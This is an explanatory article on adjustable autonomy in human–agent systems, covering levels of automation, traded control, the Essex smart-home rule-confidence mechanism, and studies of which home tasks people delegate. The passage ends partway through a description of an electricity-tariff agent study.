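# Trading control between people and software agents, and deciding how much to trust automation

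## What it means for people and software to trade control

Adjustable autonomy is an arrangement between a person and a software agent in which the agent's share of the decisions can rise or fall during use. An agent here is software that senses its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out for someone. It may run a thermostat, drive a car or work through a person's email. Much of the research concerns smart environments, such as homes and buildings, with networked devices that software can control. Engineers have also studied the arrangement in space robots, and it now matters for assistants that act on people's computers.

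Suppose a software agent controls the heating in a house. The resident has been coming home at about six, so one evening the agent starts the heating at half past five. At seven the resident finds the room too warm and turns the thermostat down. This is an override, an action by a person that cancels or replaces what the agent did or was about to do. The resident then controls the heating until bedtime, when they tap their phone to give control back to the agent. Each transfer of control, in either direction, is a handover.

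At dusk, the agent sends a message to the resident's phone asking whether to close the curtains, and it doesn't close them until the resident agrees. An approval prompt is a request like this one, for permission to take a single action. The resident locks the front door by hand and has never connected the agent to the lock. So the agent can control the heating without asking, needs permission for the curtains, and has no access to the lock. An agent's level of autonomy is how much it may decide and do without the person on a given task, so a single level would not accurately describe the whole house.

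The agent and the resident traded control of the heating, running it at different times. In shared control, both work on the same task at the same time. For example, the resident might set the brightness of the living room with a dimmer while the agent keeps correcting for the fading daylight. With traded control, problems tend to arise at the handover, because whoever takes over has to find out what happened in the meantime. If the resident opened a window at eight, an agent that resumes the heating at eleven will lose heat through it unless a sensor reports that the window is open. Shared control has no handover, but a resident who dislikes the light may not know whether the dimmer setting or the agent's correction is responsible.

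### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude that the agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the act of leaving the task to the agent. People often have one without the other, so usage figures are poor evidence of trust. Someone may trust the agent with the curtains and still draw them by hand out of habit. Reliance without trust is also common, and the terms of current products encourage it. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, when a household switches to this newer assistant, the change applies to everyone in the home at once and cannot be reversed. A lodger in that house will use the new assistant for the lights without having chosen it or formed any view of it.

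Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the agent performs the task. People over-rely on an agent when they leave it tasks it does badly, and under-rely on it when they withhold tasks it does well, so more trust is not always better. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, say that design should aim for appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance. A company that counts how many customers leave a feature switched on is measuring acceptance rather than appropriate reliance.

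### Direct control or delegation

In 1997, Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes published *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, a public debate held at two conferences about whether people should hand tasks to agents at all.

Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, argued for direct manipulation, his 1982 term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the result within about a tenth of a second and can reverse each step. His best argument was that people who can see what a system is doing and predict what it will do next are willing to take responsibility for the result. He thought talk of intelligent agents blurs that responsibility and takes away people's sense of having done the job themselves. His laboratory had also plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until officials decided on their treatment plans. Odd lines in the plot, which looked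 like a bug, were young people whom the police had picked up in drug raids in one county on one day. He argued that people notice such a pattern at once, and that it is hard to see how anyone could have programmed an agent to anticipate it.

Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, argued that people have to delegate once their workload passes a certain point. She described software that builds up a record of one person's habits and interests, acts without a prompt and keeps running while the person does something else. She said people would need it because their computers were now connected to a network that changed without any action from them, because most new users could not program a video recorder, and because the number of things to keep track of kept growing. In Kasbah, one of her group's systems, the owner of a second-hand CD could tell an agent to ask $12, accept no less than $9 and sell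 within two months, and then leave the bargaining to it.

Her strongest point was that she would not fix a car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so, because she did not want to. Better interfaces do not address that objection. But the comparison is weak in one respect because a car owner can question a mechanic and hold the mechanic to account, and Shneiderman feared people would lose that accountability.

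By the end, Maes and Shneiderman had moved close together. Maes called agents a complement to a good interface, wanted people to be able to bypass them, and said that users "must never feel out of control". Shneiderman accepted software that adapts beneath the surface, as a car engine does, as long as pressing the pedal does what the driver expects. Much of their remaining disagreement came from having different tasks in mind. Maes had deliberately picked tasks where an error, such as suggesting a dull web page, does little harm. Asked about cockpits and medical systems, Shneiderman replied that operators who are unsure what automation will do tend to switch it off, even when it might have helped them.

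A home contains both low-stakes and high-stakes tasks. A lamp that comes on at the wrong time is about as serious as a dull web page, but a front door that unlocks at the wrong time is more serious. The debate could not settle how much people should delegate at home, because neither speaker presented measurements comparing the two approaches. Shneiderman closed with a plea for studies of real users doing real tasks.

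Shneiderman added an accidental example to the published version. Maes had suggested that his autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat used that camera to photograph the event, and nearly all the pictures were useless because it focused on a small area at the centre of the frame, where it picked up the poster behind the speakers. The camera worked as designed, but Wexelblat didn't know about the focusing area and relied on the camera for more than it was built to do. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not having explained it.

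### From space robots to the home

*Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues, 1997) describes work at NASA's Johnson Space Center on robots that do most of a job alone. A human takes over for a difficult step, or to get the robot out of danger, and then gives control back. The paper puts traded control in the middle of a scale that runs from teleoperation, in which a human controls every movement from a distance, to teaming, in which robots and humans each work with full autonomy and communicate. Traded control appeals to roboticists working on space missions because an astronaut's time is expensive and routine work wastes it.

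Their systems were at an early stage. One was a simulated space station, and the other was an upcoming flight project to automate some operations of the Space Shuttle's arm. Their account of the difficulty has lasted. When the human hands back control, the robot's model of the work may no longer match the actual state of the work. If the human forgot to secure a fastener, the robot's next movement can be dangerous. The open window in the example of the evening at home is the same problem with lower stakes. Their remedy was to keep the robot's monitoring running during the human's turn, so the software could check off each step as the human did it.

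Jiang and Arkin (2015) credit this work with bringing mixed-initiative interaction, in which either party may take the lead, to teams of humans and robots. Later robotics research made the idea more precise by classifying systems according to who may change the level of autonomy during a task. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) separates human-initiative systems, in which only the operator can switch levels, from mixed-initiative systems, in which the robot's software can switch them too. The house described above is human-initiative. It would be mixed-initiative if the agent could take back control of the heating by itself an hour after the override, which would anger some residents.

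Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues describe the aim of adjustable autonomy as keeping a system at a "sweet spot" between convenience, which is being able to delegate every bit of one's work to the system, and comfort, which is not having to delegate what one cannot trust it to do adequately. Comfort depends on a judgement of the system's competence, so the sweet spot moves when the system improves or the person learns more about it. A person whose trust is badly calibrated can therefore be comfortable delegating too much or too little.

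Ball and Callaghan (2011), in *Perceptions of Autonomy*, applied the phrase and the Shneiderman–Maes dispute to homes. They pointed to a NASA Mars rover whose users can take over one subsystem while the others keep working autonomously, and saw no reason why a house should not allow the same. Their *Explorations of Autonomy* (2012) described a working version with four levels of autonomy. They tested it in the iSpace, a two-bedroom flat at the University of Essex with computer-controlled heating and lighting and electronically controlled curtains and doors. They wrote that control of the whole system or of specific tasks should "flow freely between agents and users", and that users should choose how much trust to place in the system. The design was less flexible than "freely" suggests, because it had four fixed settings and waited for the user to pick one. Still, it let residents make a choice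 that earlier designers had mostly made for them.

### Why neither extreme suits everyone

Ball and Callaghan argued for a choice because both alternatives had failings. In a house that its residents program, someone has to think of every rule (if the room is occupied, turn on the lights), enter it, and revise it when the household's habits change. They noted that some people are too busy for this, some doubt that they can manage such a complex system, and some have a disability that makes any computer hard to use. Some participants in their studies worried that their own mistakes would break something. Researchers on PERSIST, an EU-funded project, had also found that users disliked purely user-driven methods because of the mental effort.

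An agent that learns the rules by watching saves people the effort of setting them only if it guesses well. Participants at Essex expected to spend their time correcting it. Many would have let it control the lights and the air conditioning, where a mistake hardly matters, but not the curtains, which might open at an embarrassing moment. In Morphome, an earlier Finnish project, many people disliked automated homes because such homes rely on guesswork. A wrong guess is a nuisance with a lamp, but it is dangerous with a door lock or with the heating in a frail person's bedroom. Having the agent ask first does not remove the problem, since some of the Essex participants expected to be pestered with suggestions.

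Most of this evidence is about what people expected to happen. Ball and Callaghan trace the fears of constant correction and pestering to bad experiences with earlier technology. These expectations are good evidence that people want different things from an agent, but much weaker evidence of how any particular agent would behave after a year in a real house.

### Home assistants and computer agents in late 2026

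Millions of households now face the choice of how much control to give software in their own homes. Google began introducing Gemini for Home in autumn 2025, and Schenck (2026), in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*, reports that it will fully replace the older Google Assistant on home devices on 2 August 2027. Until then, the switch is optional. Amazon launched Alexa+ in 2025 and includes it in Prime subscriptions (Engadget, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). Both run on large language models, programs that are trained on vast amounts of text and can work from ordinary speech. In an example from Shivam's *How smart home is becoming interface between AI agents and physical world*, a resident tells Alexa+ that a room is too hot, and it turns on the air conditioner. Samsung and Apple are adding AI to their own home systems. Google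 also lets outside agents such as Claude and ChatGPT operate devices connected to its home system, but blocks sensitive actions such as unlocking doors.

These assistants have made one of the two extremes much less work. According to Google, a resident can use the Google Home app to turn off all the lights and close the blinds in one room with a single request, or to create an automation by describing it. Requests can also include exceptions, and Google's *Gemini for Home* gives the example of switching off every light except those in the office. Much of the work that put people off programming a house was turning what they wanted into rules, and the language model now does a good part of that.

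Agents built on language models still have to guess. The Essex agent had to infer habits from behaviour, and a language model also has to infer what a sentence means. It may also respond differently to the same request on different days, which is more frustrating when it controls the lights than when it tells a bedtime story. Google's engineers spent a lot of time on this problem when they rebuilt the company's smart-home system, 9to5Google reports. Since an update on 11 November 2026, Gemini asks a brief question, such as which room the resident means, when it cannot tell which device to operate. Before that, it proceeded by trial and error, according to TecnoAndroid's *Google Home si aggiorna* (2026). *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes for follow-up* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a fix two weeks later for a more basic fault. Gemini could lose the context when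 a resident told it to turn off the living room lights and then asked for them back on. Early users of Alexa+ have complained that it is inconsistent and that they have to check its work. Shneiderman's demand for predictability applies fully to these agents, because speech makes it easier to give an agent a task but not to foresee what the agent will do.

General computer agents raise the same choices outside the home. Mirsky and colleagues describe a personal assistant that organises someone's busy week using their calendar and email. Moving a routine appointment without asking may be fine, but cancelling an important meeting may not be. The assistant becomes useless if it asks for confirmation too often, but asking too rarely risks actions the user never wanted. It has to keep deciding whether to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control. Mirsky and colleagues note that research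 on adjustable autonomy established these problems long before language models. Delay makes them harder because other actions may already be under way by the time the person replies to a question, and sending an email to a colleague, unlike switching on a lamp, can't be undone.

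## Levels of autonomy and how a system enforces them

A level of autonomy applies to a single task, so anyone setting up a smart home must first divide its control into tasks. Ball, Callaghan and Gardner (2010), in *An Adjustable Autonomy Agent for Intelligent Environments*, imagined a mixing desk with separate sliders for heating, lighting and security. Each slider runs from full control by the agent to full control by the resident.

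Three sliders are probably too few. Security includes both locking and unlocking the front door, and unlocking it by mistake is much worse than locking it by mistake. A resident could reasonably let the agent lock up at midnight without asking but never let it unlock anything. A good way to divide tasks is by how much harm a mistake would do. But a family with forty sliders to set would probably leave most at the manufacturer's defaults.

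### Ten levels and four stages

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known scale of autonomy levels in 1978 for remotely operated undersea machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated it. Here is the scale applied to closing the curtains at dusk.

| Level | What the computer does | The curtains at dusk |
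| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | The resident notices the dusk and draws them |
| 2 | Offers every option | An app lists each curtain and position |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The app offers "bedrooms" or "ground floor" |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The app suggests the ground floor |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | They close once the resident taps "yes" |
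| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | They close in one minute unless the resident objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | They close and a message follows |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | They close, and the app has a record |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | They close, perhaps with a message |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | They close whatever the resident wants |

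The biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6. If the resident is asleep or out, the curtains stay open at level 5 and close at level 6, because the computer needs the resident's approval at level 5 but acts unless the resident objects at level 6. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the resident is told afterwards. The scale therefore combines who decides with what the resident is told, and a higher number does not always mean that the computer decides more.

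Parasuraman and colleagues also divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level. Suppose a cleaner comes to the front door while the resident is upstairs. The door camera records without telling anyone, which is level 8 for gathering information. Software compares the face with a list of expected visitors and always reports the result, which is level 7 for analysis. It then suggests letting the cleaner in, which is level 4 for the decision, and the resident walks down and turns the key, which is level 1 for the action. A resident with arthritis might instead decide alone who comes in and leave the lock to a motor. A single level for the whole door would not distinguish these two arrangements.

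Ball and Callaghan summarise the advice on choosing levels of autonomy. Designers should first look at how automation affects people's workload, awareness of what is going on, complacency and loss of skill. They should then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision would do. The reliability needed depends on the harm. An agent that misjudges one evening in a hundred will leave a lamp on three or four times a year, which most people could put up with. If an agent controlling the front door misjudged visitors at the same rate, it would sooner or later let in a stranger, so it would need to be far more reliable before anyone let it decide.

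Ball and Callaghan added a fifth function, governance, to the four stages. It covers learning new behaviour, judging how well that behaviour works and revising it. An ordinary automatic door doesn't need governance because its behaviour never changes. In a home where the agent learns, control over governance matters more than control over any one action, because a rule the agent writes today will go on producing actions for months.

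### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define levels of autonomy for language-model agents by what the user still has to do. To show that the level does not depend on the technology, they give one agent with a fixed model and tools the same job at every level, a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who plans the report and does most of the work. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a page when the user clicks a button, and completes lines of code, but it takes only actions that the user has requested or approved. At the next level, the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work with the agent. The user edits the agent's draft plan, gives it the reading, keeps the data analysis, and can take over the agent's part at any time. When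 the user is a consultant, the agent leads. The user can pause it, comment and request changes, but may be unable to edit its output directly or take control.

The agent contacts an approver only when it cannot continue alone, for instance because it needs a password or has reached an action that the user marked in advance as needing approval. It displays its plan but does not invite comments. When writing a report, it chooses a format and asks for a yes or no, whereas at the consultant level it might ask what the user wants from the report. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

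The roles fit computer work better than the ten-level scale does, because they describe a long job with many decisions. They fit traded control less well, because only the collaborator has a guaranteed way to take over, and that user also has to accept frequent conversation with the agent. The NASA robots that Kortenkamp and colleagues described could work independently for long periods and were easy to take over. That combination would be attractive in a home too, but no single level matches it.

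Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Even a very capable agent has low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action. They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean an agent's capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has high autonomy and low agency.

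Their proposed test of autonomy doesn't separate autonomy from capability so well. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks with no human help, then adds more help in each round until the agent passes a chosen score. The agent's level depends on the least help it needed to pass. A weak agent that never asks its user anything will fail the round without help, so the test will place it at a low level of autonomy, even though its design leaves the user with nothing to do. The test finds how much supervision an agent needs to do well, which is useful to know but depends partly on its capability.

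A level number such as "Level 5" means little without the name of its scale, because scales measure different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to describe and measure agents, presents the user roles alongside a scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted from the car industry's levels of driving automation. Their scale runs from a system that performs a single automated task to one that performs all tasks without oversight. A humidity-controlled bathroom fan with no manual switch would rank near the bottom of their scale because it does one thing, but at the top by user role because the resident can only watch it and cut the power.

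### How the Essex system turns a level into a mechanism

The designer has to build a mechanism that stops the agent from going beyond its level, because a scale only defines the levels. The Essex system that Ball and Callaghan tested in the iSpace flat is an example simple enough to work through by hand.

Its behaviour consists of IF-THEN rules, such as "IF the user is in the living room, THEN turn on the television". The four levels of autonomy determine how rules enter the system and how they change:

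- At full autonomy, the agent watches what the resident does, writes rules and revises them as it sees fit.
- At high autonomy, the agent still writes the rules, but none takes effect until the resident has confirmed it. The resident can accept, reject or edit each one, and the agent needs the same confirmation to change a rule.
- At low autonomy, the resident writes the rules and can ask the agent for suggestions.
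- At no autonomy, the resident writes the rules without help.

One component monitors the sensors and reports each significant change in the flat. Every active rule whose condition now holds produces an output, and a coordinator merges the outputs into one command for the devices. If no rule responds and the resident caused the change, for example by switching on a lamp, a learning component writes a new rule based on that action. The new rule starts in a "potential" set, where it has no effect on the flat. It moves to the active set when its confidence, a number between 0 and 1, is high enough.

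The system enforces a level of autonomy by limiting how much confidence the agent can give a rule. In Ball and Callaghan's example, the system is at full autonomy and a resident switches on the bedroom lamp at ten every evening. On the first evening the agent writes a rule with a confidence of 0.1, and each repetition adds 0.1. The threshold for acting is 0.9, so the rule becomes active on the ninth evening, and on the tenth the agent turns on the lamp.

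At high autonomy the agent can raise a rule's confidence no further than 0.75. The rule reaches 0.7 on the seventh evening. The eighth would take it to 0.8, but the cap holds it at 0.75, however many more evenings the resident switches on the lamp. The agent then has to ask the resident to confirm the rule. Confirmation adds the missing 0.15, and the rule becomes active at 0.9. With these numbers, the agent asks on the eighth evening, one evening before an agent at full autonomy would have activated the rule by itself. The agent collects almost the same evidence in both settings, but at high autonomy the resident can refuse the rule before it becomes active.

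With low autonomy, the agent can write rules but cannot assign them any confidence, so they serve only as suggestions. With no autonomy, it cannot learn rules or change the confidence of existing ones.

Confidence also decays, so the system eventually deletes rules for habits the resident has dropped. If confidence falls by 0.02 a day, the lamp rule gains a net 0.08 each day and becomes active on the eleventh evening instead of the ninth. But a resident might also switch on an outside light every Thursday to put out the bins. The first Thursday adds 0.1 to that rule's confidence, which decays to zero in five days, and the system then deletes the rule. The agent would never learn this habit, however regular it was. A slower decay would solve the problem, but it would also keep rules for dropped habits longer. Once a rule is active, each use adds to its confidence, so a rule in daily use should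 survive.

The resident can write a rule at any level of autonomy, and that rule has a confidence of 1 and never decays. Ball and Callaghan call this the "User is King" clause. It guarantees that the resident's rule stays active, but other rules can still affect what happens because the coordinator merges the outputs of all active rules.

The Essex levels apply to making rules. If a resident chooses "high", the agent asks once, and after that the rule runs without asking. The resident could easily miss this and expect a question every evening before the lamp comes on. On the ten-level scale, writing the rule is at level 5, while switching on the lamp is at level 7 or above.

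An earlier prototype by Ball and colleagues showed a second way to adjust the agent. It was built for a miniature room in which a simulated day had four ten-second periods, and the agent had to learn to turn the lights to maximum at night. In one trial, autonomy was set to 100%. After the user had set the lights six times, the rule's confidence reached 96 out of 100, above the threshold of 90, and the agent took over. In the other trial, autonomy was set to 50%, which capped the rule's confidence at 50 but also made the agent gain confidence faster from each observation. The agent asked the user to accept or reject the rule after three repetitions. At the first trial's rate of about 16 points per repetition, it would have reached the cap on the fourth.

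So the less autonomous agent needed less evidence before making its proposal, which is sensible when a person will check the result. These were single runs in a simplified room, with time of day as the only condition. They show that the mechanism works, but not whether residents would like it.

Ball and Callaghan also had a practical reason for moving from sliders to four fixed levels. They would have preferred continuous adjustment, like a volume control, but a person can usually step in at only a few points in an agent's work. For example, a person can confirm a rule or not, but it's unclear what partly confirming it would mean.

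### Other ways to enforce a level

A cap on confidence only makes sense in a system that learns rules. Bradshaw and colleagues, whose account Ball and Callaghan report, list four more general means of adjusting an agent's autonomy:

- Permissions allow or forbid particular actions. The agent may lock the front door but not unlock it.
- Obligations assign tasks to the agent or take them away. The agent must keep the bedroom above 18 degrees, or the resident takes that job back.
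- Resources limit what the agent has available. It can spend up to £20 a week on groceries, or run the heaters only on cheap electricity.
- Capabilities are the functions that the agent has at all. The resident switches off its learning, or removes the software that recognises faces.

A household might use all four on one agent. Permissions suit actions that would be serious even once, and a resource limit suits actions that are harmless individually but become expensive when repeated many times.

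Developers of language-model agents can also set the level of autonomy by describing it in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) used this method with agents that manage supply chains. Its prompts follow the five user roles. The second-level prompt encourages frequent exchanges with the user, while the fourth-level prompt allows the agent to involve the user only in situations that are risky or were specified in advance. The experimenters changed the level at one tier of the supply chain at a time and kept the other tiers at the middle level.

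A prompt can express things that are hard to program, such as when to ask the user a question, but it cannot guarantee that the model will comply. The experimenters describe the prompts as encouraging certain behaviour, and the model still has to interpret the words "risky situations". The Essex cap needs no interpretation, so the agent cannot reason its way from 0.75 to 0.9. A prompt alone would not reliably secure a front door, so the designer should withhold the permission in the software that operates the bolt.

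Some designs combine the two. In an experiment on messages that an agent writes for its user, *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) compared an agent that needed approval for every message, one whose user could only watch, and an intermediate one with "risk-contingent" autonomy. The intermediate agent sent messages automatically unless the system detected potentially sensitive information, in which case it held the message until the user approved it. This saves the user many approvals, but the control depends on the detector. If the detector misses someone's medical history, the message goes out without approval, as it would at full autonomy.

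### Should the user or the system change the level?

In the Essex system, which is human-initiative, the person changes the level of autonomy. Engineers also call this adaptable automation. In adaptive automation, the system changes the level itself when it detects a trigger, such as signs that the person has too much to do.

The case for adaptive automation, in which the system changes its own level, is that busy people are bad at managing their automation. The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (2026) argues that fixed levels, and levels that the pilot has to change, risk misuse, disuse or over-reliance. A pilot who most needs help may be too busy to ask for it. Gloria Calhoun argued in 2022 that people should instead keep the authority to change levels, out of concern for transparency, trust and accountability. By her count, publications on adaptive automation outnumbered those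 on adaptable automation, the kind most homes use, ten to one.

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, gave people three tasks at once: monitoring an automated system for failures, managing resources, and a tracking task that could switch between manual and automatic. In one experiment the switching depended on the participants' brain activity, and in the other the participants did it themselves. Those who controlled the switching had a fourth task, deciding when to use the automation. They managed resources less well and reported a higher workload than the other participants.

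Under high stress, people who could change the level of autonomy themselves worked more actively and felt more confident than those whose system changed it for them, according to a study by Jürgen Sauer and colleagues (2012) described in Johnson's *Teaming With Technology* (2025). Johnson adds that a system that stepped in when people performed badly sometimes increased their workload, fatigue and anxiety.

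*Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski, 2025) describes an experiment in which 27 people assembled gearboxes with a robot arm. For six of them, the robot changed its speed according to how close the person was. Eleven could change the speed with buttons, and ten worked at a fixed speed. The robot's part of the job took an average of 320 seconds when it set its own speed, 381 when the person set it and 446 when it was fixed. Compared with the fixed-speed group, people with the buttons felt more autonomous and found the work more demanding, while those with the self-adjusting robot felt more absorbed in the work.

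The fixed robot could not speed up, so a faster fixed setting might have closed much of the gap in times. People with the buttons pressed them only about once each on average. One group had only six people, so the experiment could easily have missed real differences. Berretta and colleagues conclude that the results do not consistently favour either arrangement.

Johnson's own meta-analysis statistically pools the results of 35 earlier studies. Systems with changing levels of automation did better than fixed automation or manual control on workload (0.50), trust (0.40), task performance (0.35) and safety (0.30). Each figure is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The results cannot show whether the person or the system should change the level, because Johnson pooled studies of both kinds.

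The gains seem to depend a good deal on what triggers a change in level. Johnson found the largest gains when systems responded to the person's state, such as a high workload, and smaller ones when they responded to events such as a fault. Responding to the person's poor performance brought the smallest and least consistent gains. Johnson recommends that the system change levels, explain each change and let the person override it quickly.

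Giving people a choice does not guarantee that they use it well. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let people who were controlling uncrewed vehicles choose how much information the automation gave about itself. More information made their use of the automation more accurate, but being able to choose the amount was no better than having it fixed. People chose the amount of information, not the level of autonomy, so the result is only weak evidence about what would happen if they chose the level.

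Most of these experiments put people under pressure for about an hour, with automation that could respond within seconds. A resident deciding about curtains can take days, and few homes have sensors that can reliably detect when a parent is overworked. This weakens the case for letting a home agent raise its own level of autonomy. Letting it lower its level is less worrying. If a resident has overridden the agent's lighting rule three evenings in a row, the agent could reasonably stop and ask. This only suits tasks where a pause does no harm, which excludes heating a frail person's bedroom.

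### What a single level leaves out

A critic could object that levels are the wrong thing to specify, because a level doesn't describe what the agent is able to do. Two agents whose users are both approvers have the same level, even if one can only read a calendar and the other can also send email and pay bills. A mistake by the second could do far more harm. The level also doesn't specify whether the user can reverse an action, which actions need approval, or who may change the setting.

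Much of this is right, and Feng and colleagues partly concede it. They distinguish autonomy from agency because the level of autonomy does not cover an agent's tools, and they propose autonomy certificates that would tie each level to a particular model, set of tools and environment. Google's rule that outside agents cannot unlock doors is a practical example, since it applies however much freedom the resident gives the agent elsewhere.

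Models based on stages and levels may also fail to describe what operators do in complex systems, as Jamieson and Skraaning agree in an exchange with the researcher David Kaber. Much of the evidence comes from constrained, artificial tasks, and what happens in a real control room can differ from the models' predictions in frustrating ways. The predictions may fail in a house with children and visitors too, because it isn't a controlled setting either.

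Levels are still useful because most residents can pick one of four settings, while very few would write a complete policy for a household device. A setting is nearly enough for a lamp, because the agent can only turn it on or off and either mistake is trivial. The front door needs a more detailed specification, such as that the agent may lock the door without asking but must report each time, may never unlock it, and may not change these rules.

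## Which tasks people hand over, in surveys and in lived-in homes

People want different levels of autonomy for different tasks, even within one home. Ball and Callaghan ran an online survey, published in 2011, in which 159 people said how they would run a smart home. A short animated film explained the four Essex levels, and respondents then chose a level for each of five systems. Seven people skipped these questions, and the other 152 answered as follows.

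| System | Resident writes the rules alone | Resident writes, agent suggests | Agent writes, resident confirms | Agent writes alone | Don't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lighting | 12.5% | 28.9% | 36.2% | 20.4% | 2.0% |
| Heating | 13.2% | 29.6% | 39.5% | 16.4% | 1.3% |
| Entertainment | 27.6% | 36.8% | 25.0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Security | 13.2% | 28.9% | 32.9% | 23.7% | 1.3% |
| Energy and environmental services | 3.3% | 28.3% | 39.5% | 27.6% | 1.3% |

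Entertainment was the exception. More than a quarter of respondents wanted to write every rule for it themselves, compared with 3.3% for energy and environmental services (monitoring and regulating the home's energy use). Ball and Callaghan suggest that people choose music and films by taste and mood. Sensors detect little of either, and residents already know what they want, so there is little benefit in having an agent guess.

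For the other four systems, more than half of respondents would have let the agent write the rules, but few wanted rules to take effect without the resident's approval. Even for energy, 71% chose a level at which the resident must write or confirm each rule before it takes effect.

Nearly a quarter of respondents would have left security wholly to the agent. This may be less bold than it seems, because the survey's example of security was closing and locking doors and windows when the home is empty, and it did not cover unlocking them.

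### A reversal within the survey

Earlier in the survey, the same respondents had rated how useful each level would be in a smart home. Over 80% rated full user control as useful or very useful, compared with about 70% for each of the two middle levels and about 60% for full autonomy. But when they chose a level for particular systems, full user control was the least popular choice. Averaged over the five systems, only 14% chose it, while 35% wanted the agent to write rules for them to confirm.

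Ball and Callaghan speculate that managing a whole house looked daunting once people thought about it in detail, and that people might want more control again as they got used to the technology. It is also possible that nobody changed their mind, since a rating does not force a choice and someone can find it very useful to be able to program the heating without wanting to do it themselves. If so, the answers about named systems are the better guide to what people would hand over.

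The sample was unusual. Ball and Callaghan advertised the survey by university email, on mailing lists that included computer science groups, and to personal contacts. Of the respondents, 63% were men, 68% were under 36 and 56% had at least some programming experience. People like this should find it easier than most to write rules for a house. If few of them wanted to do it alone, the general public would probably be even less keen. The questions were also hypothetical, which is a larger problem. Ball and Callaghan thought opinions could easily change again once people had experienced a real smart home.

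### Lights, curtains and bedtime

In the follow-up trials in the iSpace flat, where people could try a working system, participants handed over control of the lights and air conditioning more readily than control of the curtains. Ball and Callaghan report that people thought an agent could learn their use of lights because they saw it as routine, depending on little more than the time of day and the state of the room.

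People's use of curtains follows the time of day about as closely as their use of lights does, so it should be just as easy for an agent to learn. But a mistake with the curtains could be more embarrassing.

Other answers show that a person may want several levels of autonomy for one task. Many participants would have lowered the agent's autonomy when guests came, because their rules might not suit visitors and they did not want the agent to learn from visitors' behavior. Many also said they would give the agent a chance at harder tasks, such as choosing entertainment, and might allow it more autonomy if it did well. They preferred high autonomy to full autonomy because the agent "put it in writing first". The paper attributes these views to "many" or "some" people without giving numbers, so the trials are better evidence of why people hold a view than of how common it is.

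Morphome, the Finnish project, introduced automated technology into people's homes and found a similar division. As Ball and Callaghan summarise it, people were happy to delegate lighting and the morning alarm, but not the decision about when to go to bed. When people get up depends mostly on the next day's commitments. Bedtime also depends on their mood, what is on television and what they are doing, and it changes from night to night.

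### Heating in lived-in homes

Some researchers have put agents into homes where people live, because a short visit to a test flat cannot show what happens after the novelty wears off. Ball and Callaghan cite Michael Mozer's *Lessons from an adaptive home* (2005) as an example of an environment that programs itself by monitoring and learning from its users. Such a house is poor evidence of which tasks people would choose to hand over, because the designer has already made that choice for them.

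Alan (2016), in *People's Interaction with Future Autonomous Energy Systems in Their Everyday Lives*, describes research by Yang and colleagues on homes with a commercial learning thermostat. Residents overestimated what it could do. For example, they believed it had learned when they were at home and when they were away, and some energy was wasted as a result. They had left the heating to the thermostat partly because they misunderstood it, so their delegation reflected over-reliance as much as preference. Yang and Newman also found that a thermostat's errors were likely to frustrate people and might lead them to stop using it.

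Alan ran a heating trial in 30 British homes over four weeks in 2015. The energy price in the trial changed every half hour, and the thermostat adjusted the temperature in response. One group used sliders to set how warm they wanted the house at each price. For the other two groups, the software learned this from their changes to the temperature. In one of the learning versions, the software treated each press of the "warmer" button only as evidence of what the resident liked, so it could take two presses to raise the target by half a degree. Residents could make an exception with a separate "boost" button, which turned the heating on for an hour without affecting what the software learned.

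Residents understood the thermostat differently and used its features in different ways to respond to prices while staying comfortable. Alan assigned the thermostats, so the trial does not show which kind people would have chosen. He sent about 3,000 invitations and took the first households to volunteer, who were probably keener on the idea than their neighbours.

### Choosing an electricity tariff

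Alan's two studies of Tariff Agent are better evidence, because participants could choose the software's level of autonomy and change it at any time. The software picks a household's electricity tariff for the next day. Ten people used it for about two weeks, and then 12 other households used a revised version for 42 days.

The tariffs were simulated, but the electricity use was real, and a sensor in each home measured it. Each participant started with a budget, £30 in the shorter study and £80 in the longer one. Alan deducted the cost of each day's electricity at the tariff in force and paid out whatever remained as a shopping voucher. Participants' real bills did not change. They could choose among three levels:

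- At the suggestion-only level, the agent sent a text message when it expected another tariff to be cheaper, and switched if the person replied "Yes".
- At the semi-autonomous level, it switched by itself and sent a text to report the change.
- At the fully autonomous level, it switched without reporting the change.

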